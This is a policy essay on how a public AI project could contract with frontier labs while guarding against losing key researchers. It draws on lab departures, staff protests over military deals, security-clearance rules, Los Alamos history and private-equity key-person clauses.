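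The real loss at a lab could be larger, because hundreds of people may depend on the same training run, whereas an academic whose co-author dies can work on another paper. It could also be smaller, because a lab can reassign people within days and hire replacements with money that few universities have. Unlike a co-author who has died, a researcher who resigns may still answer a former colleague's question, but she is also working for a rival, which matters a great deal if the project's purpose is to stay ahead.

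Losing a dominant scientist can do a field some good. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 such scientists. Collaborators then published less in the dead scientist's field, while papers by outsiders rose by about 8%, and a disproportionate number of those papers became highly cited. If a project loses its head of pretraining, a deputy who disagreed with them for years may turn out to be right, but a government would be rash to count on it.

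### AI labs that lost or bought leading people

OpenAI has lost many leaders. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and chief technology officer, Mira Murati, both left in 2024, and Meta hired a group of its researchers in the summer of 2025. OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August and has since released GPT-6 Astra. It might have done better if they had all stayed, but it had enough other people who could train frontier models.

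Apple had fewer. Ruoming Pang, who led its foundation models team, left for Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues followed. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Pang's departure alone doesn't explain that decision, since Apple was already behind and had reportedly been considering other companies' models before he left.

Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the fourteen researchers named on the paper introducing Meta's Llama models still worked at the company. Llama 4, which Meta had released the month before, was a disappointment. Meta then spent heavily on new researchers, and their first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after Meta announced the team. jhallard, writing earlier that year, thought Meta had still not regained a place beside the leading American labs, and attributed such failures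 partly to the chemistry between particular researchers and leaders.

A group that already works well together can move much faster. Google released a rival coding tool, Antigravity, about four months after hiring Windsurf's leaders. The rest of Windsurf found a buyer within days of their departure and kept operating. Coding tools are much easier to build than frontier models, so this case is only a limited guide to frontier-model projects.

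It is too early to judge what Google lost when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left in June 2026. The models a lab releases in the first few months after a researcher leaves usually still contain that person's work. For the same reason, losing an important researcher might not affect a public project's results until the next generation of models.

### Whether automation reduces the dependence

jhallard argues that researchers may lose their leverage as labs automate research. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers can easily fall apart when a government puts pressure on it. If 15 executives oversaw mostly automated research instead, the lab would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to deal with those. But jhallard also allows that nobody may be able to replicate the judgement of the last 50 people in the building, who would then keep enormous leverage.

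OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use AI agents, gives some support to both possibilities. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

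The survey suggests that a lab could manage with fewer people, but it doesn't show which people the lab could spare. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The head of pretraining would normally supply such insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

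The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which should reduce a lab's reliance on the few engineers who can spot a problem early.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), contains some of the best evidence that agents can take over tacit knowledge. Researchers now ask specialist teams for help less often when an experiment breaks, apparently because agents are good at troubleshooting the company's systems. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least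 once.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. Suppose deciding what to train takes one month of a ten-month cycle. If the head of pretraining leaves and her successor needs twice as long to decide, the cycle grows by 10%. Now suppose agents cut the other nine months to three. The same slow successor would lengthen the new cycle by 25%, so automation would have made the lab more dependent on the original head, even though it depended less on most of its staff.

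Anthropic's figures are similar. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, and it helped produce the ratings. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of AI assistance.

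Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Some of a lab's most valuable knowledge therefore fits into a few paragraphs, which a researcher could remember after she leaves. Her new employer's AI agents could then help her rebuild in weeks what once took a team months. Automation may therefore make her more useful to a rival, even if it also makes her easier to replace.

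The trend supports jhallard's prediction that labs will need fewer irreplaceable people, and it is moving quickly. But the evidence from 2026 does not show that a lab can do without the people who choose its research direction. A public project signing a five-year contract now should expect to depend on fewer people over time, but it should not assume that any particular person will become replaceable.

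### Documentation, deputies and shared code

A lab can preserve much of what a researcher knows if it starts before she resigns. In 2022, Meta published a detailed logbook of the training run for its OPT-175B model, which engineers restarted by hand at least 35 times in about two months. A successor could learn from such a log which faults occurred and how people responded. It would be more useful if researchers also recorded why they made each choice and which ideas they rejected. Agents make this easier, because a researcher who works through them leaves a record of her instructions and their results.

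Under the FAR's usual research clause, the government has broad rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, but the contractor may withhold software it developed with its own money. A lab's training code will often include both. To make sure the project gets the record, the contract should therefore list the logs, code and failed experiments that the lab must hand over, and require it to do so regularly, not just at the end.

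Even good records can't include what nobody has noticed. In the 2000s, the US government needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for refurbished nuclear warheads. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers eventually rebuilt the process, but the material still came out wrong because modern purification was removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

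A deputy can learn some of what the records leave out, but only by doing the work. The head of pretraining could let her deputy direct a smaller training run while she took two weeks off and answered no messages. If the run stalled, the lab would find out what only she knew while she still worked there and could explain it. The lab would have to accept a slower run, and it would then have a second person whom rivals want to hire.

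Before choosing deputies, the lab needs to find out where it depends on one person. To measure automation, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. A public project could ask its lab for a similar inventory, listing everyone who had done each task in the past six months. A task with only one name would need a deputy, even if that person were too junior to be named in the contract.

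Software teams call the number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2019), in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub and found that more than half had a truck factor of one. About 16% had at some point lost all the developers they depended on, and 41% of those survived by attracting new ones. A lab should do better than volunteer projects because it can pay people to take over abandoned code, but its code is secret, so fewer outsiders could step in.

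Requiring several people to review and change each important part of the code reduces this risk, but it can make the code worse. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird et al., 2011) found that parts of Windows failed more often when they had many occasional contributors and less often when they had one clear main owner. A lab would probably do best to keep one owner for each part of its training system and have one or two others work on it often enough to take over.

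## Would researchers stay if their lab worked for the state?

A public contract could itself drive researchers away. Deputies and good records help a lab that loses one person, but they would help much less if the contract led half of the training team to leave at once. No frontier lab has yet become the contractor for a dedicated public AI project, so the closest evidence comes from AI company staff who opposed military contracts or the removal of their chief executive, far more of whom signed letters than left.

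### Google and Project Maven

In early 2018, many Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to classify objects in drone footage. Nearly 4,000 of them signed a petition to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018). Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed and roughly one in seven thousand left. Some of those who resigned opposed any military work. Others were angrier that executives had become less open and seemed less willing to listen.

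Google gave up its Pentagon contract over a staff protest in which very few people resigned. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), an executive told staff that June that the company would not seek to extend the work, although Google planned to continue until the contract expired the following year. No key-personnel clause could have prevented this, because the firm chose not to renew. A public AI project faces the same danger if a lab's leaders would rather drop the work than fight their staff.

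### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Hetzner (2023) reported that Altman had his job back by the end of the week.

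Very few people had left. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* names three senior researchers who quit on the Friday: Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had also resigned, and all four came back.

The threat was unusually easy to make because Microsoft had promised every employee a job, and they could expect to keep their colleagues and old leaders. Many also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have moved, and Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign and had little wish to work for Microsoft.

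The dispute shows that a legal right to run a lab is worth little without its staff, although it wasn't about government work. The board had the power to choose a chief executive but could not keep its choice in place for a week. A government that insisted on replacing a lab's leaders could face the same response from staff, especially if a company with enough computing power offered to hire the whole team.

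### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had just over 450 signatures when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. It later reached 856 signatures from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

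People who signed were asking something of their employers and did not promise to leave. More than thirty OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, took a larger risk by backing Anthropic in a court filing (Fortune, 2026).

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's deal with the Pentagon. She said that lethal autonomy and surveillance without judicial oversight had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI replied, in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), that she was not a researcher and had not led robotics engineering. Her resignation is evidence that state work can lead a senior manager to leave a lab, but it is weak evidence of whether the people who train its models would leave.

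Google signed its own deal in late April. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying that senior managers had repeatedly insisted the company would not give in. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time news of it leaked, and that the total soon reached about 1,000. Google kept the deal, and at least four people resigned over the deal or over Google's military work more broadly.

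One was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, whose resignation letter also complained that Google had abandoned its climate goals (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Another was Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, who gives his own account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He had drafted a 25-page proposal with contract terms Google could have offered instead, but the senior policy staff who were meant to assess it never replied. He left on June 9 and did not join another AI company, so neither a noncompete nor a matching offer could have kept him.

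Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, both at DeepMind, resigned in October. Kirsch had said publicly in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, but he stayed for almost six more months. Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on October 20. An official who checked a list of key people that summer would have found her still employed. A rule on reduced effort, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, would have been more likely to reveal that she had stopped working.

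| Dispute | Signed | Threatened to leave | Known to have left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | No mass threat | About 12 | Google did not renew |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | 747 | The same 747 | 4, who all returned | Altman reinstated |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | 956 | No mass threat | At least 1, from OpenAI | OpenAI made a deal |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 1,000 | No mass threat | At least 4 | Google kept the deal |

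The known 2026 departures are a minimum. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other people who had left DeepMind or were leaving. Others may have kept quiet because their contracts forbade them from ever criticising Google. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Google told its British staff in early November that it would not enforce that term against former employees. More of them may now explain why they left.

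### Why the protests of 2026 achieved less

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had made protest harder by closing many internal mailing lists. This time, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had also accepted terms similar to Google's, so a researcher who objected to military work could not avoid it by moving to most other large AI companies. Anthropic was the main exception. If every leading lab joined a public project, objectors would have no leading lab outside it to move to, which might persuade some to stay and others to leave the industry.

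Some staff have looked for ways to resist without leaving. In May, DeepMind's British workers began campaigning to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A strike could halt a public project even if every key person remained employed.

Turner thinks one person could have had more effect than a thousand signatures. He wanted Dean, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, to threaten to resign, and believes this would have stopped the deal. Because the final terms had no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean made no such threat. He is guessing about private conversations, and Google might have refused to give in to a threat. But the argument fits a contract that names twelve people, since each of them, and their employer, can see from it how much leverage a threat to leave would carry.

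A DeepMind employee told the BBC that early-career recruits could fill the jobs of those who left. That is probably true of most posts at Google, but it is much less reassuring to a government that chose a lab because particular people worked there.

None of these disputes shows how many researchers would leave a lab that worked mainly for the state. Google's Pentagon deal was a small part of its business, and someone who disliked it could keep working on a consumer product. On a dedicated public project, the whole training team would know it was working for the state, which could push the departure rate well above anything seen so far. The rate could also be lower, because a civilian project might have aims that the protesters share. The staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" opposed two uses of AI, not all government work.

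Surveys suggest that researchers' willingness to work for the state depends a good deal on what the work is for. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed American AI professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2020. Most were positive or neutral about work funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing to do it when the project was humanitarian. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but little opposition to work on military logistics. Both surveys predate the rise of the present labs, and answers about a hypothetical project are a poor guide to who will resign.

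### Clearances and citizenship

The government could also lose researchers who want to stay, because its security rules might keep them off the work. Under Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information in the United States, only citizens, not green-card holders, can normally get a security clearance. An agency with a compelling reason may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific contract. The agency must be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life, and may share only what the United States would release to that person's country. The rules for contractors also exclude top-secret material from this access.

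If the head of pretraining were a Chinese citizen with a green card, officials could name her in an unclassified contract, classify her best method a year later, and then be unable to let her into meetings about it. A Canadian in her position would have a better chance of limited access. Even American citizens can be refused clearance, since investigators consider close relatives abroad, debts and drug use. If the contract copied the petroleum reserve's $600,000 cut without an exception for refused clearances, the lab might have to pay for replacing someone the government had excluded.

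Export controls are somewhat looser. They can restrict what a lab shows a foreign employee even inside the United States, but they treat permanent residents much like citizens. An unclassified project under export controls could keep the head of pretraining if that person were a permanent resident, but the lab might need a licence to share the work with a colleague on a temporary work visa.

No one appears to publish the citizenship of frontier labs' researchers. The best substitute is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank, which examined researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so about 63% had taken it abroad. The data don't show current citizenship, and many of those who came from abroad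 will have become US citizens since. They also miss people who moved to America as children, and labs that publish little.

If the twelve people in the contract matched that group, seven or eight would have earned their first degree abroad. If half of those had since become American citizens, about four would still be foreign nationals. The number could be higher at some labs. The New York Times reported that all eleven researchers Meta named when it launched its superintelligence team in 2025 were immigrants, seven of them born in China.

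An international project could clear citizens of all its member countries, which would help a British or Canadian researcher at an American site but not the Chinese researchers, who are the largest foreign group in MacroPolo's figures. The lab could give them unclassified work, but someone who loses access to the most important research has a good reason to leave. A clause restricting reassignment would only confirm that the researcher had lost that access.

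Governments can relax these rules when they want someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi, an Italian who became an American citizen only in 1944, was legally an enemy alien for much of 1942, while he led the work on the first nuclear reactor in Chicago. In 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, over the objections of security officers. Relaxing the rules carried a real risk, since Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. But so did David Greenglass, who came from New York, so a citizenship test would not have kept the secret.

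### Researchers who chose public work

Some researchers have left private labs to work for governments. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and Jade Leung left OpenAI to join Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has built a technical staff of more than a hundred while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000, far below what frontier labs pay. This is good evidence that a public purpose can attract capable people, but weaker evidence that researchers would stay at a lab that became a state contractor. Everyone at the institute chose to work for the state, whereas the lab's researchers would have joined a company that only later began working for it. The institute also studies frontier models rather than building them.

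Computing power might be a stronger attraction. In the 2020 survey, AI professionals rated access to unique resources and interesting problems among the main benefits of defence-funded research. A researcher who left the state lab would lose the chance to work on training runs as large as those Forethought proposes. No government has yet tested this, because the companies still have the biggest machines for training AI. The attraction would fade if a private rival caught up in computing power.

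According to Slashdot, Altman said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build AGI, though he thought nationalisation unlikely. A chief executive's opinion doesn't show whether his researchers would stay if the government took over.

A lab's sense of purpose seems to keep people, but a public contract could damage it. Low (2026) reports that Amodei, who had refused to match Meta's offers, said Anthropic had lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI had lost several dozen, and that he credited Anthropic's mission. Many DeepMind staff had joined to do good with AI, and Turner notes that its founders obtained a promise against military use when they sold the company to Google in 2014. That purpose had helped DeepMind recruit, but it also gave Turner a reason to leave once he thought Google had broken the promise.

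### Los Alamos during the war and after it

Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, is the best historical example of scientists joining a state project in large numbers. The University of California ran it under a government contract, so the civilian scientists worked for a contractor, as the AI lab's researchers would. Recruiting them was hard. Oppenheimer later recalled that many scientists and their families were troubled by the idea of disappearing into the New Mexico desert for an unknown period under nearly military conditions.

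The first plan was to make the scientists army officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Bacher agreed to come only on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. The Army never carried out the plan. By 1945, more than 3,000 people worked at the laboratory. Many of the scientists had come because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and some were refugees who knew the Nazi government firsthand.

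Almost all of the Los Alamos scientists stayed after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the war with Japan continued, the first test was two months away, and people wanted to know whether the bomb would work. In July, seventy scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition urging President Truman to limit the bomb's use, but like most of Google's petitioners, they did not resign.

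When the war ended, the staff of Los Alamos fell from over 3,000 to around 1,000. Oppenheimer, Fermi, and Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, went back to teaching. The loss of a shared aim was only one cause. Many of those who left were soldiers, who had never been free to resign and were now being discharged by the Army. Universities were hiring again, the housing was poor, and Congress did not settle who would control atomic energy until August 1946. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but the scientists' own choices give some idea of how much the shared aim mattered.

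Edward Teller, who wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb, asked the new director, Norris Bradbury, for a vigorous programme of weapons research. Bradbury could not promise one, and Teller left for Chicago in early 1946. He returned in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test. Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but joined after the Korean War began in 1950. Bradbury, who had agreed to run the laboratory for six months, stayed for twenty-five years.

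A public AI project could face a similar exodus if it recruited people to win a race. The race might end because the project had succeeded or because its rivals had signed a treaty. Researchers who had put off better offers or a quieter life would then feel free to leave, just when the government needed people who understood the new system well enough to keep it under control.

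## Which arrangements tie people more closely than the standard clause?

The standard clause gives the government a say in who succeeds a researcher, but it includes no promise from her and no plan for her departure. A public project could add approved deputies, a minimum team strength and key-person events, all of which bind only the lab. It could also add written undertakings, retention money and public jobs, which apply directly to the researcher.

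| Arrangement | Who promises what | What a resignation triggers | Main cost | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved deputies | The lab promises a trained successor for each post | The deputy takes over at once | Leading researchers' time | None specific, but the deputy can resign too |
| Required team strength | The lab promises to keep a minimum number of researchers | Nothing, until the team falls below the minimum | Higher pay and spare staff | US preference for contracts that specify results |
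| Key-person event | The lab accepts a pause if certain people leave | New training runs stop until the project agrees to resume | Idle computers | Rules on penalties, if the lab also loses money |
| Written undertaking | The researcher promises the project notice and a handover | Her duty to give both | A payment to her | Courts won't order her to work |
| Retention money | The project promises her a sum on a set date | She loses the sum | Bonuses, including for people who would have stayed anyway | The cap on reimbursed pay |
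| Public job or secondment | She agrees to work under officials | The project loses her, perhaps after a notice period | Her salary, and her absence from the lab | Civil service pay limits and conflict-of-interest law |

### A minimum number of researchers

Suppose a contract names twenty researchers, each with a 15% chance of leaving in any year. Each has a 72.25% chance of staying for two years (0.85 × 0.85), near the middle of the range SignalFire found at four large labs. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty stay for two years is about 0.15% (0.7225^20). A lab that promised to keep all twenty for that long would almost certainly break its promise, though it could expect to keep about 14 of them.

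The contract could instead require the lab to keep at least twelve of the twenty researchers. The chance that exactly k researchers stay is C(20, k) × 0.7225^k × 0.2775^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from twenty. Adding up the results for k from twelve to twenty gives a 92.5% chance that at least twelve stay. The table shows how this changes with the rule and the assumptions.

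| Rule | Assumption | Chance the lab meets it for two years |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty stay | 15% leave each year, independently | 0.15% |
| At least 14 stay | Same | 69% |
| At least 12 stay | Same | 92.5% |
| At least 10 stay | Same | 99.1% |
| At least 3 stay in each of four teams of five | Same | 56% |
| At least 12 stay | 20% leave each year, independently | 73% |
| At least 12 stay | 15% a year, but each team of five stays or leaves together | 69% |

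Under a simple minimum of twelve people, the lab could lose all five of its pretraining specialists and still comply, with fifteen people left. Requiring three people from each team also keeps at least twelve, but the lab would meet that rule only 56% of the time. The project therefore has to choose between a rule the lab can usually meet and one that protects each speciality. It could make the stricter rule easier to meet by counting newcomers whom the contracting officer has approved.

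US agencies that wanted to require a minimum headcount would have to reconcile it with the government's preference for buying results. Under *FAR Overhaul*, service contracts should, as far as practicable, describe the outcome the government wants rather than the contractor's methods or the expected amount of effort, and a minimum headcount specifies effort. Officials could put the minimum in a separate clause, as they already do with key people, but they should expect to explain why describing the finished model wasn't enough.

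### When researchers leave together

The 92.5% figure depends on researchers deciding independently, but they often decide together. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, and several of Ruoming Pang's colleagues followed him from Apple to Meta. A rival that hires a team leader has good reason to ask whom she wants to bring.

In the last row of the table, each person is as likely to leave as before, and the average number who stay is still 14.45. But the lab now breaks the rule as soon as two teams leave, so the chance of meeting it falls to 69%. The chance of the worst outcomes, in which five or fewer researchers remain, changes much more, rising from about one in 65,000 to about one in fifteen.

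Real teams are less closely tied than the one in this example, so it exaggerates the effect of friendships and shared loyalties. However, it leaves out events that make everyone more likely to leave in the same month, such as a new military use for the model or the dismissal of a popular chief executive. A project that relied on the figure based on independent departures would be least prepared for the departures that could stop its work altogether.

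### Approved deputies

If the contracting officer has approved a deputy for each post in advance, the deputy can take over on the day a researcher resigns, but the project can no longer refuse that successor.

One deputy per post isn't enough for long. If deputies are as likely to leave as the people they would replace, a given post has a 7.7% chance of losing both its holder and its deputy within two years. With twenty posts, the chance that this happens to at least one is about 80%. The contract should require the lab to train a new deputy whenever one leaves or takes over a post, perhaps within sixty days.

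GCA's *Call-Off Schedule 7 (Key Supplier Staff)*, a template from the British government's central buying agency, requires the supplier to arrange temporary cover for short absences and normally to give at least three months' notice before replacing someone. The notice rule has no exception for resignation, so a careful supplier would put three months' notice in its own employment contracts. An earlier version, Contracts Finder's *Call-Off Schedule 7 (Key Supplier Staff)* (2021), lets the buyer ask for copies of those contracts, so officials could check the notice period.

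In London, three months' notice would give a deputy time to manage part of a training run while the departing researcher watched. A lab in San Francisco could ask for the same notice, but it could not make the researcher work through it.

### Key-person events

Private equity investors have a problem similar to the public project's. They promise money for years because they trust a few managers, who can all resign. Many fund agreements therefore name key people and give investors stated rights if a "key-person event" occurs. Goodwin's *How Long Do Funds Suspend the Investment Period* (2024) explains that this happens when a certain number of the named people leave or stop giving the fund the time they promised. The fund then usually has to stop making new investments.

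According to Preqin's *Remedial actions following key person events in investment funds*, which uses data from March 2026, 97% of private equity funds have this pause, and it lasts about 170 days on average. During that time, the managers can propose a replacement or try to persuade investors that the fund doesn't need one.

Investors usually decide by vote whether the fund can resume making new investments. Goodwin's *How Do Fund Sponsors Resolve a Key Person Event?* (2024) reports that about two thirds of funds with a vote put the question to all investors, and the rest put it to an advisory committee. If the event isn't resolved in time, 92% of funds permanently lose the right to make new investments. They can normally still manage and put more money into the companies they already own. ILPA, an association of fund investors, recommends making the pause permanent within 180 days unless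 a large majority votes to resume, with the manager's own stake excluded from the vote.

In a public AI project, a new large training run would be the equivalent of a new investment. The contract could bar the lab from starting one if the head of pretraining left, or if fewer than twelve of the twenty researchers remained. The lab would still keep existing models running, fix security faults and perhaps finish a run already under way. The project's member governments would then vote on whether to accept the lab's new team.

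The trigger works in a fund because the investors still hold most of the money. A public project would need similar control over the computers for the next run. If the lab owned them, it could switch them to commercial work during the pause and might even benefit from it.

A pause also costs an AI project far more than it costs a fund, because chips lose value every month, while money that investors haven't yet handed over can earn interest elsewhere. At the earlier example's rate of $2 million a day in idle computing, a 170-day pause would cost $340 million. A 30-day pause would cost $60 million, or less if the project used the computers to test existing models in the meantime. An AI contract should probably copy the trigger from fund contracts but set a shorter pause.

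Fund agreements are better than the Energy Department's template at identifying the right people. ILPA advises investors to name whoever will determine the fund's results, regardless of title, and not just the founders. Preqin's *Defining and enforcing key person time and attention standards* finds that the most common trigger is a failure to devote enough time. Senior people often have to give the fund "substantially all" of their working time while it is investing, and less afterwards. A significant minority of agreements also make a change of control a trigger. This could help a public project if another company bought the lab, but the wording would have to be broader to cover a rival that licensed the lab's technology and hired its leaders.

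The contract should also make it easy to tell whether the event has occurred. Mondaq's *How to negotiate key person provisions* warns against leaving this to a long process. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that some fund advisers had not followed their key-person process or had given investors inaccurate information about departures. A project could guard against this by asking each named researcher every quarter how much of her time, if any, she still spends on it.

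These figures describe what fund agreements contain but don't measure whether the terms persuade managers to stay. The same Mondaq guide also recommends robust employment contracts with senior managers, which suggests that a key-person event alone does not keep them from leaving.

### What officials may ask of a contractor's staff

The US ban on personal services contracts limits how closely a project can tie itself to the lab's researchers, because it stops officials from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were government employees. The codified regulation, *Part 37* (2026), still had the old section on personal services in March, but *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten Part 37 through temporary deviations.

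The rewritten text in *FAR Overhaul* applies even if the government only appears to supervise or control contractor employees as its own.

A project's chief scientist could safely order a training run and choose the tests the finished model must pass. If he told each of the lab's twenty researchers what to do every morning and approved their holidays, he would be treating them as his staff. The wording on appearances means officials should also be careful about giving the lab's people government job titles or placing them under a civil servant on an organisation chart.

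These limits don't prevent the project from naming people, approving deputies, setting a minimum number or pausing training runs, because those terms are promises by the lab. A direct promise from a researcher is harder to classify. A promise to give the project ninety days' notice should be safe, because she remains under the lab's supervision, but a promise to follow an official's instructions for two years probably isn't.

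Part 37 also bars agencies from buying advisory services to bypass civil service pay limits or competitive hiring. The rule should not affect a contract to train a frontier model, because such a contract is not mainly for advice. But an agency that paid a departed researcher $3 million to "advise" the team she used to lead would risk violating the rule.

Congress could write an exception into the law creating a public AI project. The existing exception for experts and consultants covers only occasional work or work lasting up to a year. An international body that signed contracts in its own name would not be bound by Part 37, though its members might impose similar rules.

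### Undertakings and retention money

A written undertaking works best if it covers things a researcher can reasonably do after deciding to leave. She might promise ninety days' notice, two weeks of recorded interviews with her deputy, and answers to a few questions a month for half a year. If she broke these promises, the project would struggle to prove its losses. Paying her only after the handover avoids most of this problem, because she has a reason to finish and the project has no money to recover if she doesn't.

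A researcher's new employer may object to the monthly questions, and the project may not want to send them to someone at a rival. Notice and interviews are therefore more useful than later advice. The project should ask for the undertaking when she joins and is keen to do the work, rather than waiting until she has another offer.

The project could also pay her to stay. Suppose it offers each of the twenty researchers $2 million if they are still there after two years, and this cuts the yearly chance of leaving from 15% to 10%. An average of 16.2 would then stay, instead of 14.45. The bonuses would cost about $32.4 million, or $18.5 million for each additional researcher kept, because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. This may still be a good bargain because, if researchers leave independently, the chance that fewer than twelve remain drops from 7.5% to 0.7%.

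A rival can replace this publicly funded bonus as easily as one from the lab. However, the project can keep paying it if the researcher moves to a successor contractor, whereas a bonus from the lab would normally end with her job there. Reimbursed pay is capped, so the project would probably need to fund the bonus through a grant programme or an international fund.

### Secondment and public jobs

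Under a secondment, a researcher works temporarily for the government but remains employed by her company. The main US programme for exchanging staff with outside organisations covers universities, other governments and nonprofits, but not ordinary companies. The Defense Department has separate authority to exchange staff with private firms, generally for up to two years with a possible extension. The department, the company and the employee all sign the agreement, and an employee who breaks it without good reason can owe the government the cost of the assignment.

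This gives the government a direct promise from the researcher, backed by a penalty. But she has to agree to go, and a secondment into the department takes her away from the lab team that made her valuable. It may be more useful for the government to place a dozen of its own scientists in the lab, where they would pick up some of the know-how that researchers never write down. Employees who take part in the Defense Department's programme must afterwards work for the government for twice as long as they were away.

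Employing a researcher directly would let officials supervise her daily work without breaking the rule on personal services. She could still resign, however, and taking the job would mean giving up most of her pay, because even the special rates for critical federal posts normally stop at about $250,000 a year. Conflict-of-interest law would also generally bar her from official work that affected the value of her shares in the lab, unless she sold them or obtained a waiver. Many researchers would give up far more in shares than in salary.

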